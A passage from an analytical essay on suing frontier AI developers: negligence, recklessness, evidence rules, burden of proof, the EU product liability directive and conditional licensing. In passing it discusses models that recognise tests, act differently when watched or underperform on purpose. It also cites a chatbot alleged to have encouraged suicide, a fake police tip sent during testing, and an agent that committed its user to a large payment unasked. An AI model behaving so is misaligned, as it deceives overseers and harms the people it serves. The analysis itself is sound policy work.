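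Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about dangerous model behaviour by arguing that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers argued instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. For example, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, allege that OpenAI's chatbot encouraged him. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including on mental health, and that the model had passed. This defence depends on the inference that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in use, as does the second step in the office agent's safety case.

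A developer also cannot defend itself by claiming ignorance of something it should have found out. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a case about a worker who had installed asbestos insulation, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and required them to keep up with the science and test their products.

Hand's formula supports a duty to investigate even when it would not require a more expensive precaution. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent carries a 1-in-100 risk of causing a $10 billion loss, and a 90% chance that the risk is negligible. A $20 million safety programme would halve the risk. That is worth $50 million in the bad case and almost nothing in the good one, or about $5 million on average, so the developer can reasonably decline to buy the programme. Now suppose a $1 million study would reveal which case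 is true. There is a 10% chance that the study would lead the developer to buy the programme, for a net benefit of $30 million. The study is therefore worth about $3 million, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is careless.

That calculation assumes that the study gives a reliable answer. There may not yet be a reliable study for some steps in a safety case, such as showing that a model did not deliberately underperform in its tests. A claimant has a much better argument if the developer could have checked a step cheaply and did not, as with the Nimrod's hot air duct. If nobody can check a step, the claimant has to argue that the developer should have relied on it less, for example by limiting what the agent could do or by waiting.

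### What other developers do

Jurors may find it easier to compare a developer with its competitors than to estimate a probability. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards and customs as strong evidence of negligence. If outside assessments like those OpenAI has arranged become normal, a developer without them will have to explain why it has none.

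Showing that a defendant followed industry custom helps the defence less than showing that it broke custom helps the claimant. In March 1928, two tugs lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed the weather forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Most tug owners did not then supply radios. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand still ruled against the tugs' owner, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

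Only a few companies build frontier AI models, and they compete to release them quickly, so their habits may be a poor guide to reasonable care. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can find all of them careless if they all skip a useful check. But the radio in that case was cheap, reliable and already in use on other tugs, so a court could not apply the same reasoning to a test that nobody has invented.

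### The case for relying on negligence

Negligence is the only form of tort liability that already clearly applies to frontier AI developers. Many legal scholars think it is a poor fit for AI and would replace it with some form of stricter liability. Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School and co-wrote the article by van der Merwe and colleagues, defends negligence as the main basis for claims against these developers.

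Negligence also covers more of what developers do than product liability does. A court might treat a model as a product once a company sells it, but the Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test, before any sale. Poor security could let thieves steal a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A developer could also publish the weights for anyone to download, or give a dangerous model to a customer it had reason to distrust. In each case, a claimant can argue that the developer failed to take reasonable care.

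In a negligence case, a court can also consider a model's benefits to people other than the developer and its customers. A user might ask how much of a common medicine is safe to take. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse such questions far more often than is good for the public. Under negligence, it pays only if the decision to answer was unjustified. This is one of Ramakrishnan's main reasons for resisting strict liability.

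The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law fails where a developer relies on an uncheckable step. He argues that some harms come from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that the developer could have decided not to release the model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Releasing an AI model could be careless in the same way if it carries a large risk that nobody can reduce.

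Ramakrishnan seems right about the law, but a claim that the developer should never have released the model would be hard to win. Under Hand's formula, the cost of not releasing a model includes all the benefit people would have had from it. If that benefit is $5 billion and the possible loss is $10 billion, withholding the model is required only if the chance of that loss exceeds 50%. A three-month delay that costs $100 million is required if it cuts that chance by more than one percentage point. A claimant will usually do better to identify a delay, a test or a restriction that the developer should have chosen.

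Negligence law also leaves some victims of careless developers without a claim, because it rarely allows damages for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Suppose an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer tested it badly. A human seller who defrauded the customer would be liable, but under current law the customer may have no claim against anyone. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care that AI agents do not do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. For hacking, courts would have to borrow from the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Ramakrishnan would also let some claimants reach a jury by proving only that the model clearly malfunctioned.

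### Careless or reckless?

A developer can be negligent by failing to notice a risk it should have noticed. Recklessness is more serious, and generally means knowing about a substantial risk and disregarding it. If an evaluator warns the office agent's developer in writing that the model can recognise its tests, and the developer releases the agent the next day without looking into the warning, a jury could call that reckless. Reckless indifference to other people's rights can justify punitive damages. If nobody at the company had asked whether the model recognised tests, the developer might be negligent but would probably not be reckless. A law that punished only recklessness would therefore favour a company that never asked.

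Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, appeared to propose such a law in September 2026. He announced a bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, and told a Senate hearing that people who make an AI agent "in a reckless kind of way" should be responsible for the damage, Roll Call reported.

Hawley's bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, seems to set a lower bar for liability than his speech did. He and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it by October 1 (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As 葉 describes the terms, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known,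 that its agent was capable of hacking. "Reasonable" and "should have known" are terms from negligence. 葉's report is a summary in Chinese, so the bill's exact wording could change the comparison.

Hawley has used a negligence standard before, in his AI LEAD Act of 2025 with the Illinois Democrat Dick Durbin. The bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025).

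Under the 2026 bill, claimants could easily show that a frontier developer knew its agent could hack. OpenAI, for example, has published its findings on Astra's hacking abilities. The main question at trial would be whether the safeguards were reasonable, which raises the same problems of cost and probability as an ordinary negligence claim. The bill would change the penalties more than the test of fault. It provides for criminal as well as civil liability, allows state attorneys general to bring cases, and could send executives to prison, according to Murphy. American law seldom imposes prison sentences for conduct so close to ordinary carelessness.

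The bill still has to pass both chambers of Congress, and Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

### Does the threat of a lawsuit discourage testing?

According to Ramakrishnan, the most serious problem with relying on liability is that it can discourage developers from learning about the risks they create. If a developer runs a new safety test, gets a worrying result, and an accident follows, the result helps the claimant prove that the model could cause that kind of harm. It also helps prove that the developer knew, which could lead to punitive damages. If the developer never runs the test, the claimant doesn't have that evidence.

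How attractive testing is depends on what the developer can do with the result. If it can fix the problem cheaply, testing reduces the chance of an accident and gives the developer evidence of reasonable care. Testing is less attractive if the result is likely to be ambiguous or the fix would be expensive. For example, a test might suggest that a model sometimes recognises evaluations, without showing how often or whether it matters. The developer would then have a written record of its doubts and no clear way to resolve them. An honest register of defeaters has the same drawback, because a claimant could use any open entry as evidence.

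Liability can also push a developer toward a riskier form of release. When customers use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can keep logs that later connect the model to an attack. If the developer instead publishes the weights, which is riskier, victims may never learn which model the attacker used, and the developer is less likely to be held liable. Under negligence, a court can count the decision to publish against the developer, which partly offsets this incentive.

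Manufacturers of cars and chemicals face similar temptations, but regulators can order them to test their products and disclose what they find. AI developers face much less regulation of this kind. They also employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so the public depends heavily on what these developers choose to investigate.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real, although most of it comes from other industries. In 1997 the law professors Margaret Berger and Wendy Wagner each argued that the rules on proving causation gave makers of toxic substances a reason not to study them. Their case rested largely on incentives and the history of particular products. Cybersecurity is a closer parallel. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods drew on more than sixty interviews with people who handle data breaches.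 They found that lawyers often restricted what investigators wrote down and whom they told, and sometimes asked for no written report, because a report might end up in court. The companies still investigated, but their security staff could learn less from the results.

Lawsuits can also reveal information. In a study of car recalls that Ramakrishnan cites, Conor Dwyer Reynolds found that private lawyers investigating accidents had directly helped to start some of the recalls. The Raine family's complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week, which is the kind of decision a company would not normally publicise. A claimant who has to prove carelessness has a reason to look for such decisions.

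Hospitals that admit mistakes do not always face more claims. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from about 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no control group, and claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. The hospitals also insured themselves, so they could offer to pay without an outside insurer's consent.

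Nobody has measured how much liability deters AI safety research. Developers have published reports of damaging incidents and admitted weaknesses in their safety cases, so fear of lawsuits has not silenced them completely. But outsiders cannot count the tests that a developer decided not to run. The cybersecurity evidence suggests that companies may keep investigating but leave less of a record, so the first place to look for an effect is in what developers write down and share.

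### Making it safer to look

One remedy is to protect people who report problems, as American aviation has done since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names. NASA collects the reports because workers were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

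The FAA's promise does not stop an injured passenger from suing, so the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a more useful model for lawsuits. It keeps out of court many of the safety analyses that hospitals send to approved organisations, but patients can still obtain their ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer's analysis of why its monitoring failed while still letting claimants obtain the logs of what the agent did. Legislators would have to define the protected material narrowly, or developers could hide ordinary evidence by labelling it safety analysis.

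AI has only parts of such a system. California and New York require frontier developers to report certain incidents. But according to 葉, the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told Hawley's hearing that companies have no legal duty to report that hackers or hostile groups have exploited their frontier models. An incident report could help a private claimant even with the White House task force's reported leniency.

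Federal Rule of Evidence 407 already bars a claimant from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the company was careless or its product defective. If the office agent wrecks a customer's records in March and the developer strengthens its monitoring in April, the customer cannot use the April change to prove that the developer was at fault. Without this rule, a developer might delay the improvement until the case was over.

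Rule 407 gives much less protection to research. It covers changes made after the injury, so a claimant can still use a register of doubts from before the release. Courts have often let claimants use a company's investigation of an accident even when they excluded the repair that followed. A judge can also admit the repair for another purpose, such as showing that a safeguard was feasible if the developer denies it. And someone the agent harmed in June could use the April improvement to show that the developer already knew about the problem, because the improvement came before that injury.

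Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make a developer that loses a negligence case pay extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent people to look for such risks. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such people. He also goes further than *The T.J. Hooper* by proposing extra penalties for a liable company if a comparable developer used a specific safety measure that could plausibly have prevented the catastrophe and the company did not.

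These penalties would give a developer a reason to run a test even if it feared the result. But they apply only after a claimant has won, so they do little about harms that nobody traces to a model. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and independent reviewers to check that they do, before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that such rules might be premature and that tort law was the better way to regulate AI. He changed his mind because models with highly dangerous capabilities have begun to appear.

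## Can a claimant win by disproving one premise?

A claimant can seldom win just by disproving one premise of a safety case. If one step is wrong, the argument no longer supports its conclusion. But the model may still have been safe enough, the developer may have had good reason to believe the step, and something else may have caused the harm. The claimant has to address each of these possibilities, mostly using evidence that the developer holds. Before release, the developer has to persuade others that the model is safe, so the same objection carries much more weight.

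### Before release

Suppose an outside reviewer reads the safety case for the office agent and objects that the model may have recognised its tests. This objection is a defeater, a reason to doubt that the model will behave in use as it did in tests. The developer might answer it by showing that the model behaves the same way in a realistic copy of a customer's systems. Otherwise, the developer can change the agent, restrict the release or accept the doubt. The reviewer does not have to prove that the model recognised its tests. If an accident would be severe, a 20% chance that it did may be reason enough to delay the release.

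Disproving one premise only helps if somebody can refuse the release. DeepMind's outside reviewers could not tell whether its safety case on scheming had informed any release decision, and OpenAI employs the senior reviewers who can veto its training runs.

Reviewing is fairly cheap. The DeepMind review took about four person-months, or roughly 640 hours, which would cost $320,000 at $500 an hour. That is tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. Delay probably costs a developer more than the reviewers' fees. Six full-time reviewers would need about three weeks for a review of that size, and a developer that updates its agent every two months would have to repeat some of the work each time.

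A developer can also respond to a defeater by replacing the premise. That can be sensible, as when companies in 2025 turned to extra safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. But each new version of the argument also gives reviewers another chance to approve an unsound one by mistake. Suppose reviewers catch an unsound argument 70% of the time. A developer that submits one has a 30% chance of approval. If it can submit three different unsound arguments in turn, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent, the chance that they approve at least one is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Reviewers should therefore ask to see the developer's abandoned arguments as well as its final one.

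### Obtaining the safety case

After an accident, the claimant usually starts with little evidence. In federal court, the complaint must state facts that make the claim plausible, or the judge will dismiss it. The claimant can normally use discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, only after the complaint meets that standard. A customer whose records the office agent destroyed would know what was lost but might not know that the developer had doubts about its monitoring.

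In discovery, the claimant can ask for the safety case, the register of doubts, the test results and the logs. The developer will probably object that these contain trade secrets, but judges usually deal with that by restricting who may read them. Legal privilege is a bigger obstacle. If the developer's lawyers commissioned a report to prepare for a lawsuit, the claimant generally cannot get it. A safety case that the developer wrote to decide on a release should be harder to withhold. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One refused to hand over a report on the breach by the security firm Mandiant. A federal judge ordered the bank to produce it in 2020, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

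Logs may help the claimant more than the safety case does. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, treats the record of what the user asked and what the agent then did as the main evidence in such cases. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log would show that he had authorised outreach and when the agent committed him to a large payment without asking. Courts can order a developer to produce logs in bulk. In copyright litigation brought by the *New York Times* and other publishers, a federal judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with users' identities removed.

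The claimant's expert will also want to test the model. By then the developer may have updated or withdrawn it, and a fair test needs the same tools, memory and permissions that the agent had at the time of the incident. Even with these, a model can respond differently to the same instructions on each run. If the agent destroys the records in 3 of 100 reruns, the expert has shown that it can do so, but the developer can point out that it didn't in the other 97.

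### Finding an expert

Most jurors cannot tell whether a set of evaluations was good enough, so the claimant needs a witness who can explain this. Ramakrishnan thinks suitable witnesses will be scarce. Former employees of the frontier developers founded many of the leading organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and make up much of their staff. He thinks it reasonable to suppose that many still hold shares or options in the companies they left, and have friends there. The testing organisations also depend on developers for access to models, and a developer need not renew that access for someone who has just testified against it. Academics have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

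Arrangements that improve review before release could make this worse. The organisations that now assess OpenAI's models from the inside will know more about them than anyone else outside the company, but they may have agreed to keep much of what they know confidential. A court can order them to testify about what they saw, but it is much harder to make an unwilling expert spend months building the claimant's argument.

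Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, though they rarely do. In the 1990s, when thousands of women claimed that silicone breast implants had given them immune diseases, a judge appointed a panel of four scientists. In 1998 the panel reported that the evidence did not show a link, which badly damaged the remaining claims. A neutral expert on AI might similarly confirm that the developer's inference was unproven but find that the claimant's was unproven too.

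### The analytical gap

Before a jury can hear an expert's opinion, the judge must decide whether it is reliable enough. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side calling the expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might consider whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards govern its use and whether the field accepts it. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar.

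An expert might testify that the office agent recognised its tests because it behaved differently when the tests looked more realistic. Other researchers can repeat and criticise that comparison, which counts in the expert's favour. The method's error rate is harder to establish, because to measure how often it wrongly finds that a model recognised a test, the expert would need some models known to have recognised tests and others known not to have.

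*General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) shows where such testimony tends to fail. Robert Joiner, an electrician who had smoked, developed lung cancer in his thirties after working around fluid contaminated with PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies in which scientists injected infant mice with massive doses of PCBs, but the mice developed a different cancer from his. The experts also cited four studies of workers, but one did not conclude that PCBs were to blame, and another did not involve PCBs. The Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts' opinions, and said a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between an expert's data and conclusion.

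The developer's own argument may contain the same kind of gap. The developer tested the agent, found nothing wrong and concluded that it would behave well in customers' offices. The claimant's expert can point out that this conclusion goes beyond the data. But the expert must also explain what the agent did in this customer's office and why, and the available data may again be laboratory tests of a slightly different version. The expert cannot draw conclusions from those tests either if nobody knows how behaviour in tests relates to behaviour in use.

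Steps that nobody could check hurt the claimant more than the developer, because the claimant has the burden of proof. If the developer calls an expert to defend its safety case, Rule 702 applies to that expert too, and the judge could exclude both sides' experts. The claimant usually cannot win without an expert, though the developer can, so the case may end before a jury hears it. An appeal court will overturn the judge's decision on an expert only for an abuse of discretion, so a sceptical trial judge's ruling can decide the case.

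Joiner's experts had argued that the studies together supported their opinion, even if no single study was enough. Justice John Paul Stevens thought that was a legitimate scientific method. A federal appeals court later accepted a version of it in *Milward v. Acuity* (2011), in which a refrigeration technician blamed benzene for his rare leukaemia. The court let his expert weigh several kinds of evidence to conclude that benzene could cause the disease. Expert witnesses on AI will often need to be allowed to do the same, because a single evaluation rarely proves much. The technician's claim still failed in 2016, when the court upheld the exclusion of his other expert, who was to testify that benzene had caused the technician's leukaemia.

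### Linking the premise to the harm

The technician's problem is likely to recur with AI. A claimant might prove that a premise was false and that the developer was careless to rely on it, but still fail to show that the carelessness caused the harm. The office agent may have deleted the records because the customer's administrator gave it the wrong permissions, in which case better tests would have made no difference.

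Suppose careful testing would have reduced the rate of such accidents from 4 to 3 in every 10,000 customers. The developer's carelessness then accounts for one accident in four, so each claimant has only a 25% chance of having been harmed by it. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, all four claimants lose. The chance would exceed 50% only if testing would have more than halved the accident rate. The *Daubert* families lost for a similar reason in 1995, when an appeals court found that their experts could not show that the drug more than doubled the risk.

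A claimant who complains about a missing test also has to prove what would have happened if the developer had run it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the test would have found the problem, an 80% chance that the developer would then have fixed it, and an 80% chance that the fix would have prevented the accident. Each step is likely, but the chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 45%, which is not enough. Florida's state courts are stricter. In civil cases, they don't let a claimant who relies on circumstantial evidence base one inference on another unless the evidence excludes every other reasonable inference at the first step.

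Developers could once also argue that the AI had acted on its own. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), noted that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves in ways its developer could not predict. The bill, now law, bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. Some scholars consider such failures foreseeable as a class, even if no particular one is. Yao accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but argues that it does not show how to divide blame when several parties contributed to the harm.

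### The conjunction paradox

In the example of the missing test, the claimant lost because three likely steps were unlikely to all be true. Courts usually assess the elements of a claim separately. A judge tells the jury that the claimant must prove each element, such as breach and causation, to be more likely than not. Suppose breach and causation are independent and the jury puts each at 0.6. The claimant wins, although the chance that both are true is only 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen made this conjunction paradox famous in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

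One reply is that the elements are rarely independent. A log showing that the agent ignored a warning and then wiped the records may support both breach and causation. If the two elements are always true or false together, the joint probability is 0.6, and the paradox disappears. If they are true together as rarely as possible, it falls to 0.2. The size of the problem therefore varies with the evidence, and a link between the elements will not always remove it.

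Courts could instead require the whole claim to be more likely than not. If a claim had two independent elements of equal strength, the claimant would have to prove each to a probability of about 71%, and with three, about 79%. Doubts about the elements would accumulate, as doubts about the steps do when a careful reviewer assesses a safety case. Legislators would also make a claim harder to win each time they split an element in two, even if they added no new requirement.

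The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo think jurors compare explanations rather than multiply probabilities. Edward Cheng's *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof* (2013) puts a similar idea in numerical form. In the example, there is a 0.36 chance that the developer was careless and caused the harm, a 0.24 chance that it was careless but something else caused the harm, a 0.24 chance that the agent caused the harm without any carelessness, and a 0.16 chance of neither. The claimant's account is the most probable of the four, and the developer can reach 0.64 only by adding three accounts that contradict one another.

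Cheng's reply describes trials well, but it doesn't remove the errors. In 100 such cases, the developer would pay in all 100 but should pay in only 36, so 64 outcomes would be wrong. If the claimants lost every case, 36 would be wrong. The paradox therefore gives developers a fair complaint, at least when the elements are independent.

The same arithmetic can favour developers when the claimant attacks a safety case. Suppose each of the five steps in the office agent's argument has an 85% chance of being true, independently of the others. There is a 56% chance that at least one is false, so the argument is probably unsound. But each particular step has only a 15% chance of being false, so a claimant who has to pick one and disprove it will lose. The claimant would do better to argue that the developer should not have relied on the argument as a whole.

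### When nobody can prove a step true or false

No amount of discovery or expertise will settle some steps. Under the ordinary rule, a jury that finds the evidence evenly balanced must decide for the developer. Senators Hawley and Durbin's AI LEAD Act would largely keep this rule. The text reproduced by congress.wiki requires claimants to prove their case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The rule is easy to defend when both sides know equally little, but less so when the developer chose which tests to run, holds the results and could have waited.

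Ramakrishnan proposes a moderate change that he calls a malfunction doctrine. If the claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the judge would let the jury decide whether the developer was careless, even without an expert or any other evidence of carelessness. He suggests defining a malfunction as either behavior that would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, or behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety. His examples include a chatbot that encourages a user to commit suicide. Stanciuc mentions a fake tip that Anthropic's models sent to police during testing, which might have met the first definition if it had happened outside a test and injured somebody.

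Courts have long accepted similar reasoning. In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a man in the street. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court accepted that barrels do not usually fall from warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Many American states have a comparable rule for products that plainly malfunction. Ramakrishnan would adapt that rule to negligence, so that it also covers models a developer uses internally or gives away. The jury could still find for the developer, and the claimant would still have to prove causation.

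The comparison with the barrel is weaker if careful developers' models also malfunction. Suppose half of all developers are careful. If careless developers' agents wipe a customer's records twice as often as careful developers' agents, there is a 67% chance that a given accident came from a careless developer. If they do so only 10% more often, the chance is about 52%, so the accident is almost no evidence of carelessness. The doctrine therefore works best for failures that developers know how to prevent. If nobody knows how to prevent a failure, a jury that infers carelessness from the malfunction would often, in effect, be imposing strict liability.

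Congress could also make developers liable whether or not they were careless. On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to a press release on Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm done by their agents. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. If so, the draft would make carelessness irrelevant rather than shift the burden of proving it. A claimant would not have to disprove any premise of the safety case, and proving them all would not be a defense for the developer. The two sides would presumably still argue about whether the agent caused the harm.

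Britain has reversed the burden of proof for workplace safety, but in criminal cases. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 40 makes the accused prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck had overturned and killed its driver. The House of Lords held that prosecutors had to prove only that the employer had exposed the driver to a material risk. They did not have to identify what the employer should have done differently. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had found the reversed burden fair, partly because employers choose to run the business and know what precautions they took.

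That reasoning fits AI developers well. But a successful prosecution leads to a fine, which does not compensate the victim. Section 47 of the Act also bars people from suing for breach of its general duties, though a victim can still sue in negligence and use the conviction as evidence. Because the Act concerns health and safety, it would not help a business that lost only money or records.

### Treating the model as a product

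A claimant who sues over a defective product may not have to prove that anyone was careless, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. The *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, includes a finding that existing law has produced inconsistent results for software and AI.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known American decision to treat an AI system as a product. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. The company argued that it provided a service and that the chatbots' words were protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that she ruled the app could be a product and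 that the claims concerned defects in its design, not the ideas it expressed. One alleged defect was that the app did not check users' ages.

This was an early ruling by one trial judge, who had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. The distinction between design and expression could also be harder to apply in other cases. A missing age check is clearly part of a design, but if a claimant complains that training made the model too agreeable, the design is harder to separate from what the model said.

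Even if a model is a product, the claimant must prove a defect, often by describing a safer design the developer could have used. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls this a "significant hurdle" and prefers strict liability for catastrophic harm. The AI LEAD Act may help somewhat, because it would sometimes let a court infer a design defect from the circumstances, according to *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Leake & Andersson. Such an inference would resemble the malfunction doctrine.

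### The European directive

The European Union has gone further in helping claimants with proof. Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 product liability law and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that customers use over the internet. The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive helps with proving the defect and the causal link.

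A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. Many European countries have nothing like American discovery, so this power to order disclosure is a large change. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.

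The most important rule for uncheckable steps applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume them. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but it may lack the evidence to do so if nobody can check the step.

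The presumption's effect will depend on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so "likely" should be a much easier standard to meet. In Ireland, claimants already need to show only that a fact is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little unless courts read "likely" as a lower standard than that.

The developer also has a state-of-the-art defence. It escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. Because the test isn't limited to what the developer knew, it gains nothing by failing to look. An English case under the 1985 directive suggests that the defence may be narrow. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from infected blood. For part of the period no test could identify the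 infected bags, but the judge rejected the defence because the risk was known. If courts in the EU took the same view, the defence would fail for most of the doubts in a developer's register and would mainly cover failures that nobody had imagined.

Member states can opt out of the defence. Under the old law, Finland and Luxembourg excluded it for every product, and Spain excluded it for food and medicines. The new directive lets states keep these exclusions, or add new ones for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. A developer could therefore be liable for a model in Finland but not for the same model in France.

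Each state has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In December 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to replace the country's Product Liability Act. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. The directive will not cover models already on the market, and courts may have to decide when an update turns an old model into a new product.

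The directive also leaves out many of the losses that AI agents are likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property that the owner used solely for work, and data used for work even if the owner also used the data privately. A firm whose records the office agent wiped would get nothing, but a patient injured because a hospital lost its records might get compensation. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Britain still has a 1987 law based on the older directive.

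| Rule | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | Who loses if the step stays unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Carelessness, causation and damage | The claimant |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine | A clear malfunction, causation and damage | Either side, as the jury decides |
| CLAIM Act draft, as reported | Harm caused by the developer's agent | The developer on care, probably the claimant on causation |
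| Section 40 (criminal) | Exposure to a material risk | The employer |
| EU directive, when proof is excessively difficult | Damage, and a likely defect or causal link | The developer, unless it rebuts the presumption |

These rules also differ in how much evidence they bring out. A developer that faces a presumption for withholding documents has a reason to hand them over, and shifting the burden of proof can encourage a developer to run a test it has avoided. But if no test exists, a presumption only decides who pays. The case for making the developer pay must then rest on something other than proof, such as its having chosen to take the risk and earned money from it. That argument is stronger for doubts about the model's safety than for doubts about causation, because a developer that loses every unresolved dispute about causation will pay for some accidents its model played no part in.

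### What a premise challenge costs in court

Injured people in America usually pay their lawyers a share of what they win, and the lawyers advance the expenses. Suppose a claim against a frontier developer needs $600,000 for experts and computing and has a 30% chance of success. The lawyer loses that money if the claim fails, so the expected loss is $420,000. If the lawyer's share is a third, the award has to exceed $4.2 million to cover that expected loss, without counting the lawyer's own time. Many people with real but smaller injuries would not find a lawyer. A malfunction doctrine would help them most, because it removes much of the need for experts.

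The developer already employs people who understand the model, and it can spread the cost of defending one inference over every case that involves it. Claimants can reduce this advantage by pooling their cases, but only after enough people have suffered similar harm.

These disputes also take years. The technician in *Milward* sued in 2007 and finally lost in 2016. Frontier developers replace their models within months, so a court that took a third as long would be ruling on a model that few people still used.

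A judgment against a developer over an old model may do little to help people harmed by a new one. American courts sometimes let later claimants rely on a finding against the same company, but only if the issue is identical. A finding that one model's tests failed to predict its behaviour does not prove the same about its successor, for which the developer may have run different tests or relied on monitoring instead. The next claimant would need to start again by obtaining the new safety case and finding an expert.

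## Can a regulator license safety measures under conditions?

A regulator could permit a release only while certain premises hold. This would let it deal with a doubtful step while the model is still in use, whereas courts tend to rule on a model after its developer has replaced it. Under such a conditional licence, the regulator approves a named safety measure for a stated model, use and environment. The licence lists the premises, and the developer must monitor each one. The licence also names the events that suspend it and sets an expiry date.

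Although the step still can't be checked, these conditions limit the harm if it is wrong and let the regulator act on a warning sign without first proving that the model is dangerous.

### A sample licence for the office agent

The third step in the office agent's safety case is that monitoring catches harmful acts in time to stop them. Suppose the monitor is a second AI system that reads each action the agent proposes and holds anything irreversible, such as deleting records or paying an invoice, until a check clears it.

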